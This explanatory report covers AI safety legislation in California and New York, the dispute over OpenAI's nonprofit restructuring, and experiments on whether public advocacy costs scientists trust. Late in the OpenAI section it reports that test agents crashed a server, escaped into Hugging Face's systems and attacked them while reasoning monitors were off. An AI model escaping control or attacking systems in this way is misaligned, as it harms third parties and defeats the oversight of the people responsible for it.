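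The American Innovators Network, backed by a16z, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising to sway voters against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Google displayed its advertisements about the RAISE Act more than six million times, according to Transformer. Its advertisements on X warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs. Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning and formerly worked at the data company Palantir, was not a neutral source, since he sponsored the bill. He said that some of the investors opposing it had declined to comment on his early drafts. He had given the leading AI companies a draft a year earlier, and some had replied in detail.

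New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. Hochul's opening proposal replaced almost all of the RAISE Act's text with wording from SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she treated this as her best offer, and the two sides were deadlocked for a time. Legislative leaders then won back several stronger provisions before she signed the bill on 19 December.

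| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the strictest duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban on release |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours, with wider grounds for reporting | Within 72 hours, including when the company reasonably believes an incident has happened |
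| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General and homeland security officials | Attorney General and a new AI office in the Department of Financial Services |

The reporting deadline was the sponsors' clearest success. Hochul had proposed the 15 days in SB 53, and only for incidents that had definitely happened. Developers must also explain in detail how they will "handle" a risk, rather than how they "approach" it, as in SB 53. The difference may matter in court, because a company can describe its approach to a danger without promising to deal with it. The new office can add transparency requirements by regulation, whereas SB 53 relies on existing agencies.

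The losses were larger. A revenue test largely exempts a company such as Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has no revenue but is thought to train very large models. It may also exclude Chinese developers with lower sales. The release ban, which was removed, was the provision closest to the scientists' warning that companies might release systems they knew to be dangerous. Under the final law, a company must publish its plans and keep to them, but no separate rule stops it from releasing a model that has failed the company's own tests.

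Hochul did not publicly explain why she chose SB 53 as the model. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably expected less resistance from industry. California had also made the choice easier by first passing a weaker law that several of the RAISE Act's scientific supporters had endorsed. Hinton could consistently support both bills because he thought either was better than nothing. But once he had backed SB 53, Hochul could adopt its text and still claim to have a law that leading scientists favoured.

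### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In 2024 the professors cited congressional gridlock as a reason for states to act, and that gridlock has since protected the laws the states passed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill.

President Trump then tried to act alone. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he warned states that they might face lawsuits if they regulated AI. The New York Law Journal (2025) treated Hochul's signature eight days later as an act of defiance. A leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules. Phillips-Robins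 and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority to do this and expect any effective override to come from Congress.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the federal draft with compulsory audits in June 2026. It would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Supporters of the 2025 state bills face a difficult choice, because the draft could replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the twice-yearly outside audits that both laws lack, but would also prevent states from going further while it was in force.

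The dispute was continuing at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy organisation, had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the previous December. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The public may learn little from the incident reports filed under it, because they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

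Industry's warning about a patchwork of state laws has proved only partly right. California and New York now share most of their definitions and the same basic transparency duties, and either can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard. Illinois differs from both by requiring audits, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported its bill.

| Bill | Scientists' support | What they endorsed | What became law |
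|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Joint letter with 21 signatories, including all four | Voluntary certification by private standard-setters, with protection from lawsuits | State recognition of voluntary auditors, with no protection from lawsuits (September 2026) |
| SB 53 | Separate statements by Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | The same main duties, without the annual audit in an earlier version (September 2025) |
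| RAISE Act | Hinton's support, and a letter from nearly 40 experts | Safety plans, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and fines of up to $30 million | SB 53's framework with faster incident reports and a new office, no release ban, and fines of up to $3 million (December 2025) |

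## The letters against OpenAI's restructuring

After the veto of SB 1047, Hinton and Russell backed people who wanted a federal court, and later two state attorneys general, to use existing law to hold OpenAI to the promises in its founding documents.

### A charity in charge of a business

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not to serve "the private gain of any person". OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, according to Not For Private Gain, but its leaders concluded they would need billions.

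In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit managed it through a wholly owned company, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission above any obligation to make a profit. Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the cap. The nonprofit would also govern AGI if OpenAI built it, and Microsoft, a key investor, had no rights to that technology. OpenAI's charter also included a "stop-and-assist" promise. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

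A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, so state attorneys general can do so instead. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI was a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because the nonprofit held its assets in California. Their authority also covered the business as long as the nonprofit managed it.

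The nonprofit's control was weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, who threatened to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft. About 90% of the staff signed a letter supporting him, and the board took him back. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, recounts these events.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would receive shares in it and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed to raise money on conventional terms, and that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Booth reported in *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In* that investors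 in a $40 billion funding round, completed in March 2025, could withdraw half the money if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

### The court brief of December 2024

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million and now owned a rival, xAI, sued the company in August 2024. At the end of December, Encode asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting only the part of his requested injunction that would block the restructuring (*Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief*, 2024).

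Hinton and Russell both supplied statements for Encode to publish with the brief, though neither wrote the brief itself. Hinton pointed out that OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax benefits as a nonprofit. He said that letting it tear up those promises when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem". This argument about fairness and incentives required no expertise in neural networks. Russell said that the nonprofit's board would be giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk. He also called it abhorrent that investors' calculations of profit and loss alone should decide human existence. That overstated the legal change, because the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a public benefit as well as profit.

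Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief but refused the injunction in March 2025. Booth reported that her decision depended largely on whether Musk had standing to sue, and that she thought his claim about OpenAI's charitable purpose deserved a trial. She later declined to admit the brief Lessig had filed for twelve former employees. The attorneys general did not face the same doubt about standing, so the next letter went to them.

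### The argument of *Not for Private Gain*

The signatories published their letter on 23 April 2025. It is dated 17 April, the same date as the letter for SB 813. Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, wrote most of its 25 pages with Sunny Gandhi of Encode and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

The signatories based their argument on OpenAI's charitable purpose. They argued that building AGI was one way to pursue the mission but not the mission itself, as Brockman had said publicly in 2019. OpenAI therefore could not justify a decision merely by showing that it would help the company build AGI.

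They also said the directors had a duty to that purpose. They cited a 1991 case, *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which Delaware's highest court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it and protect the charity's assets. A charity has no legal power to take an action that clearly threatens its purpose, even if directors with nothing to gain approve it.

The letter then listed what the public would lose. OpenAI's leaders would no longer have to put the mission before profit, and the attorneys general could no longer enforce that duty. By default, the nonprofit would also lose its rights to any AGI OpenAI built, and press reports suggested that the caps on profit would end. OpenAI had not said whether it would keep a majority of independent directors or its stop-and-assist promise. If the new company's directors neglected the public benefit, only shareholders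 could sue them, and most shareholders would want higher returns.

OpenAI had promised that the restructuring would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The signatories answered that a charity must use donations for the purpose they were given for, and that no sum could buy as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had. They compared the plan to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They added that the promised shares would only replace the nonprofit's existing financial interest, so it might receive nothing for giving up control.

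The legal case was strong because it relied on OpenAI's documents and its leaders' statements. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission, and OpenAI had not explained what had changed since.

The claim that no price could be high enough is more doubtful. Control of OpenAI is valuable to humanity only while OpenAI is a leading developer, and a company that cannot raise money will not remain one. The signatories replied that OpenAI had yet to show the world would be safer if it reached AGI before its competitors. They cited reports of rushed safety tests, a broken promise to give safety researchers a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and the exit agreements that had silenced departing staff. They added that if OpenAI feared a Chinese company would win, it could help another American developer.

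Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* was sympathetic to the letter but suggested that a truly independent foundation with $150 billion, devoted to lobbying for binding limits on advanced AI, might serve the mission better than control of one company among several. The signatories did not discuss this possibility, but OpenAI had not offered anything like it.

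### What the different signatories brought

The letter's 35 individual signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, among them Hedley and Daniel Kokotajlo. One of the ten, Nisan Stiennon, wrote in a separate statement that OpenAI might one day build technology that "could get us all killed", and that the company's duty to humanity meant it must not give up nonprofit control.

The lawyers could assess the corporate plan directly. Michael Dorff of UCLA had written a book about public benefit corporations, and Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard is a leading scholar of corporate governance.

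Three economists signed: Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, both Nobel laureates, and Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago. Hart won the prize for his work on contracts, much of it about who should hold power when a contract cannot foresee every situation, which is close to the question of who should control AGI. Zingales argued that a cap of 100 times an investor's money hardly limits fundraising, so the real reason for moving control had to be escaping the duty to humanity. OpenAI later told Bonta that many potential investors had stayed out of recent rounds because of its structure. Its October 2024 round was reportedly oversubscribed, which Obsolete thought contradicted this claim, but a round can attract more money than it needs even if many investors refuse to join.

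The signatories included Hinton, Russell, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face and several former OpenAI researchers. The researchers gave readers who thought of AGI as ordinary software a reason to see the dispute as more than a technical question of charity law. Russell told Booth that the nonprofit's authority over the company was an "off-switch" that the plan would disable. That was a fair summary of the legal position, although the events of November 2023 had shown how hard that authority was to use.

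The SB 1047 letter made claims about economics and foreign regulation, but its only signatories were three computer scientists and one lawyer. Hinton and Russell opposed the restructuring alongside corporate lawyers and economists, so readers had much less reason to object that scientists were writing outside their field.

Hinton also wrote that he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk" to hold OpenAI to its mission. He had supported a brief in Musk's lawsuit four months earlier, so he probably thought being associated with Musk was a disadvantage.

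An OpenAI spokesperson told Booth that the nonprofit would be strengthened and that the new structure resembled Anthropic's, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers said in May that none of its signatories worked for a competitor. OpenAI had given Fortune (2025) almost the same sentence on 11 April, in reply to the twelve former employees' brief, so it may have reused that statement.

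### Reversal, follow-up and reply

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. OpenAI would still remove the caps on profit, which it said had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. The finance chief of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, said that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed".

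The letter's organisers had a similar suspicion. In a follow-up sent to the attorneys general on 12 May, Not for Private Gain (2025) explained how the nonprofit could keep its votes and still lose control of the company's conduct. As controlling shareholder, the nonprofit would choose the directors, but they would have to balance profit against the mission. If it fired them for favouring profit, their successors would have the same legal duty and might make the same decision. No reported case in over a decade had enforced a Delaware public benefit corporation's duty to its mission.

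They proposed stating in the company's certificate of incorporation that the mission comes first. They also wanted the nonprofit to have the power to fire directors and executives, or another means of enforcement at least as strong as the attorneys general's existing oversight. Dorff and four of the organisers signed. Hinton, Russell and Lessig did not, although this letter was closer than the April one to the terms the attorneys general eventually obtained.

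OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May, mainly to answer a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups that had petitioned him in April. They confirmed that the nonprofit could fire the company's directors. They also named Musk nearly twenty times and wrote that the legal arguments against the plan "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". The organisers of *Not for Private Gain* told Obsolete that they were independent and had taken no money from Musk or any other competitor. The accusation also fitted them badly because their letter had argued that the nonprofit should not sell control at any price, while Musk had offered $97.4 billion for its assets.

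In August the organisers and two other groups published the transparency letter to OpenAI. According to Encode (2025), the signatories asked whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission first, whether it would keep its charter, what would happen to the profit caps, and whether it planned to commercialise AGI. They also asked to see the operating agreement that bound the for-profit to the mission. The signatories now included Hinton, Russell, Lessig, the actor Stephen Fry and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. This was the least demanding of the six texts that Hinton signed or endorsed, since OpenAI could have answered every question without changing its plans.

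### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, once Bonta and Jennings had agreed not to oppose it. The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's assessment, published in November.

| | Before the change | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on safety and security | Mission before profit | Balance of mission and profit | Mission only |
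| Other decisions | Mission before profit | Balance of mission and profit | Balance of mission and profit |
| Nonprofit's control | Full management | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can remove them |
| Nonprofit's power to halt a release | Yes | No | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
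| Governance of AGI | Nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Stop-and-assist promise | Yes | No commitment | Yes, but not in the certificate of incorporation |

The attorneys general won their biggest concessions on safety. Under the terms listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member.

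The organisers still saw two ways the nonprofit's control could fail. Everyone on its board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would be supervising themselves. Other shareholders could remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. This second danger looks smaller, because if each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it.

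The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the same terms more favourably, reporting that the nonprofit needed some way to keep control alongside powerful new investors and had kept the power to name and remove the company's directors. The nonprofit does have that power in law, but it protects the mission only if the nonprofit's directors are willing to use it against a company that most of them also run.

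The nonprofit's 26% stake is harder to judge. It is worth far more than the $30 billion that newspapers had reported in January. But under the old rules the nonprofit would have received all profits above the cap, which could have been most of the wealth from AGI if OpenAI had succeeded on the scale it hoped for. Instead it received a warrant for an undisclosed number of additional shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The organisers worried that the warrant would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when caution was safer.

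The public's biggest loss was that the nonprofit no longer has the right to decide what happens to AGI once OpenAI builds it, though it can block a dangerous release and choose the company's directors. The duty to consider only the mission also does not expressly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with the public's.

### Why OpenAI gave ground

The attorneys general's inquiries probably mattered most. After news of the plan emerged, Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, six months before *Not for Private Gain*. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation of a year and a half, which would have started around the spring of 2024. Jennings credited OpenAI's reversal in May to her and Bonta's "engagement and prompting". She had a reason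 to claim credit, but OpenAI also cited its talks with their offices, and both officials could threaten to go to court.

Jennings also said that she had focused from the start on the safety mission, nonprofit control and fair treatment of the nonprofit. If so, she learned little from the April letter about what to protect. Its list of safeguards came largely from OpenAI's announcement of the 2019 structure and Altman's testimony, which her office's lawyers could have found themselves.

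Musk also contributed to OpenAI's reversal in May 2025, perhaps unintentionally. His lawsuit kept the restructuring plan in doubt, and his $97.4 billion bid made a $30 billion stake for the nonprofit look small. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by him. Keeping the nonprofit in control therefore also protected OpenAI's management, which may have made the reversal easier to accept.

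The California coalition had mainly wanted Bonta to make sure that the nonprofit received proper compensation. OpenAI's lawyers wrote a 13-page reply. The coalition may have helped to raise the nonprofit's stake, but Jennings had hired her own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the terms.

The evidence that the letters had influence is stronger for the period after May than before it. Twelve days is a short time for a public letter to reverse a plan worth billions of dollars, especially with two official inquiries already under way. In the follow-up letter, however, the organisers asked for the certificate of incorporation to include a clause putting the mission first, and the final certificate contains a narrower version, limited to safety and security. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, which introduces an interview with Whitmer, credits both public pressure and scrutiny by the attorneys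 general. Any direct influence probably came more from the lawyers' drafting than from the scientists' names.

Hinton and Russell may still have helped by showing that opposition to the plan was not confined to OpenAI's competitors. In April 2025 Bonta's office had refused to let Musk sue on California's behalf, noting his interests in xAI. Critics with no rival business would have been useful to an official who wanted to act against OpenAI without appearing to help Musk. Journalists noticed the scientists' names, and Booth and Obsolete both introduced the letter by naming Hinton. But Jennings mentioned neither scientist when she announced the settlement, and no official has said that either affected the outcome.

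### Musk's defeat and the first year of the agreement

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took under two hours to unanimously reject his claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They found that he had sued too late. Swift and Miller (2026) explain in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 2021, more than three years before he filed.

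The verdict was advisory, but Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that the jury had not decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. The central legal argument of *Not for Private Gain* is therefore still untested in court.

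The trial produced the best evidence that the safety committee has used its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. Not for Private Gain (2026), a review the organisers published in September, welcomed this but noted that the public does not know which models he meant or why the committee intervened.

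OpenAI has also met its one-year deadline to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, concluded that this met the agreement's minimum requirements but not its intent, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Two of those nine, who joined in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

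The organisers found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company, although it had recruited staff for its grants. It had no chief executive either. The agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit the resources and staff it reasonably needs, so this may be a breach. An outsider cannot tell without knowing what help the committee receives in private.

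The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 raised a more serious question about the agreement. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing the agents' hacking abilities three days later. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning on those tests.

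Under the agreement, safety decisions like these must be based on the mission alone. The committee's best-known power, to stop a release, was of little use against a model that had escaped during testing. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have demanded changes if it had known about the earlier signs. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about them. The company later had the committee oversee its investigation, slowed some training and promised to revise its main safety policy, which it had last updated in April 2025.

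OpenAI also asked Governor Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. SB 1047, which the company had opposed in 2024, would have required both.

Bonta had promised to keep a close eye on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had demanded information from the company in late September, and on 16 November he sued it. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. In it, Bonta also writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

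Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally, so he did not need the restructuring agreement to bring the case. He sued both the company and the nonprofit that oversees it, now called the OpenAI Foundation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

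## Experiments on whether advocacy costs scientists trust

To measure how signing a letter affects a scientist's reputation, researchers need to compare people who have read an endorsement with similar people who have not. The fate of a bill or a corporate plan is little help. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2014, mostly with climate scientists. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign readers to a neutral text or to one in which a scientist takes a side, then ask everyone how much they trust the scientist. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the ratings is good evidence that the advocacy caused it.

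### Scientists who back a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known of these experiments in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. They showed over 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. The post came in six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without naming a policy, asked for limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations, or argued for more nuclear plants.

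Readers trusted Wilson as much when he called for limits on coal as when he reported a finding, according to a co-author's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Only the post about nuclear power lowered his credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* described the drop as slight. Trust in the scientific community hardly changed, whichever post people read.

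The content of the policy must have mattered more than how specific it was, because the limit on coal was just as specific as the recommendation of nuclear power. PsyPost instead took the result to mean that Americans object when a scientist endorses a specific standpoint. Kotcher's team, quoted in IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn’t be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*, gave one possible reason: some people wrongly believe that nuclear power is a major cause of climate change, and they could reasonably doubt a climate scientist who recommended it.

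Several of the same researchers then deliberately varied the policy. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues showed 2,453 American adults part of a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the danger, while others also read Wilson's call for either a mild law or one that the researchers expected to divide people. Everyone then rated him from 1 to 8 on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence. The table shows how each proposal changed his average rating. Its figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), published after the researchers found errors in their data. Changes marked "uncertain" could be due to chance.

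| Topic | Mild proposal | Change | Divisive proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand-washing | +0.22 (uncertain) | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 (uncertain) | Limits on medicinal use | −0.17 (uncertain) |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28 | Limits on building near the coast | +0.26 |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30 | Binding regulation | −0.01 (uncertain) |

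The standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how widely they spread, was 1.42 points. Advocating compulsory flu shots therefore lowered Wilson's rating by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In an earlier test, a separate group of Americans rated compulsory flu shots the most controversial of the four divisive proposals and the limits on coastal building the least. Wilson lost trust over the flu shots and gained it over the coastal limits. But controversy doesn't explain everything, because the climate regulation did him no measurable harm even though people found it more controversial than the marijuana limits. Beall and colleagues suspected that people minded the flu law more because it would affect everyone's body, while few people own coastal land.

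In a survey by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2021), 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. People thought a hypothetical scientist who did so was less objective and more concerned with society's interests, but no less honest or trustworthy.

Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) found the most favourable result for advocates in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*. In January 2025 they gave 996 Dutch adults a short article about replacing garden tiles with plants, attributed to a fictional professor of ecology and climate. In the neutral version he described the benefits. In the other version he also told readers to remove their tiles, recommended financial aid for greener gardens and mentioned that he had removed his own tiles. People who read the second version rated him slightly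 more credible, by at most about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

This result only weakly supports advocacy in general, because few people object to garden plants and the professor's story about his own garden may have won readers over by itself. The gain was statistically clear only when the researchers combined groups that had seen different pictures. People who worried little about climate change tended to trust the professor less when he advocated, even though the subject was gardening.

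### What an average rating can hide

Van Sebille and colleagues took their nine questions from Kotcher's experiment, and Beall's team used the same nine qualities. Readers judged whether the scientist was expert, intelligent, competent, honest, sincere, trustworthy, sensitive, concerned about society and caring. The score did not include a question about whether he was unbiased. This omission matters because the depletion hypothesis predicts that the public will lose trust in a scientist when it learns that he has a side. A scientist who came across as more caring but less impartial could keep the same score or even improve it.

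Some experiments suggest that advocacy makes a scientist seem less impartial. Cologna's participants thought the advocate less objective. Beall and colleagues asked separately whether Wilson had written to provide impartial information. On a seven-point scale, agreement fell by 0.68 points when he proposed compulsory flu shots and by 0.43 when he proposed limits on medicinal marijuana, although the marijuana proposal did not clearly change his overall score. The Dutch readers of the advocacy text were also more likely to think it mostly gave the author's opinion, though nearly all of them still thought he had based it on scientific research.

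Readers may not mind a scientist taking a side if they think he is doing it to serve the public. In Beall's data, people who believed that Wilson wanted to serve the public rated him much more highly, and people who thought he was promoting himself rated him somewhat lower. Believing that he was motivated by his political views made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the other motives people attributed to him. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers could not randomly assign beliefs about motives. People who already liked Wilson may have assumed that his motives were good.

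### Scientists who protest

Signing an open letter is more forceful than promoting an interview on Facebook but milder than blocking a road. Experiments on protest therefore suggest how badly signing a letter might damage trust in a scientist.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. Some versions said that an environmental scientist had endorsed or joined the protest, and others named no scientist. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. The scientist's involvement did not change trust in environmental scientists generally, and Republicans reacted no differently from Democrats in this respect.

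The experiment provides less evidence about the scientist's own reputation. Readers trusted him about as much when he joined the protest as when he only endorsed it, but no version showed him staying out of the dispute. The researchers therefore could not have detected damage to his credibility if endorsing and joining had caused it equally. Many readers also paid him little attention. Only 29% of those who had read about him mentioned him when asked to summarise how the media had portrayed the protest.

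In the first experiment in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists. One went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other explained research to the public "as a neutral expert". Readers thought the activist slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, and slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed with both scientists about equally.

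In the second experiment, 636 Americans compared a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking a railway with one who taught and organised lectures. Trust in the arrested scientist's expertise was 0.63 standard deviations lower, and trust in that scientist's whole field was 0.25 standard deviations lower. People on the political right reacted more strongly. The arrested scientist's expertise still scored 5.4 out of 7, so most people trusted the scientist despite the arrest.

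These experiments probably overstate how much trust a scientist would lose by signing an ordinary letter. Every participant read about both kinds of scientist, which encouraged them to compare the two. In the first experiment, the activist also said that the research was closely aligned with "my politics". Hinton, Bengio and Russell have said nothing like this in their letters. They argued from the dangers of the technology, and a reader could accept that argument without sharing their politics.

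### Scientists who back a candidate

The largest loss of trust followed an election endorsement. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump for US president. The following summer, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

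| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Belief that Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (uncertain) |
| Belief that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (uncertain) |
| Belief that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (uncertain) |

The figures above are in standard deviations. The endorsement also changed what people did. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. About 37% of Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for an article from Nature, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement changed hardly anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

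Milder partisanship also reduces trust. In another online experiment, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated profiles of invented academics whose social media posts ranged from politically neutral to strongly left- or right-wing. Readers found the neutral academics most credible. The more strongly an academic leaned to either side, the less readers trusted the academic's research and wanted to read it. These drops were largest among readers with opposing politics.

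Surveys before and after the 2017 March for Science, a series of rallies in the United States, similarly found that liberals' opinions of scientists had improved and conservatives' had worsened. People were not randomly assigned to hear about the march, so other news from those weeks may have contributed to these changes.

### Why the results differ

Zhang attributes the difference from Kotcher's result to the degree of advocacy. The climate scientist Simon Donner had proposed a scale from objective statements of fact to statements that depend heavily on a scientist's values. Telling people how to vote is closer to the values end of that scale than recommending a policy, so it should reduce trust in a scientist more.

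This fits the contrast between a candidate and a policy but not the differences among policies. Limiting coal and building more nuclear plants are at about the same point on Donner's scale, as are requiring flu shots and limiting coastal building. In each pair, only one proposal lowered Wilson's credibility.

Disagreement is a better explanation, because people who are unsure how good a source is judge it partly by whether its messages fit what they already believe. A person who dislikes nuclear power has some reason to think less of a scientist who recommends it, just as a Trump supporter has some reason to think less of a journal that prefers Biden. An election produces the strongest reaction because almost everyone has already chosen a side and many feel loyal to it, while few people feel that way about coastal planning.

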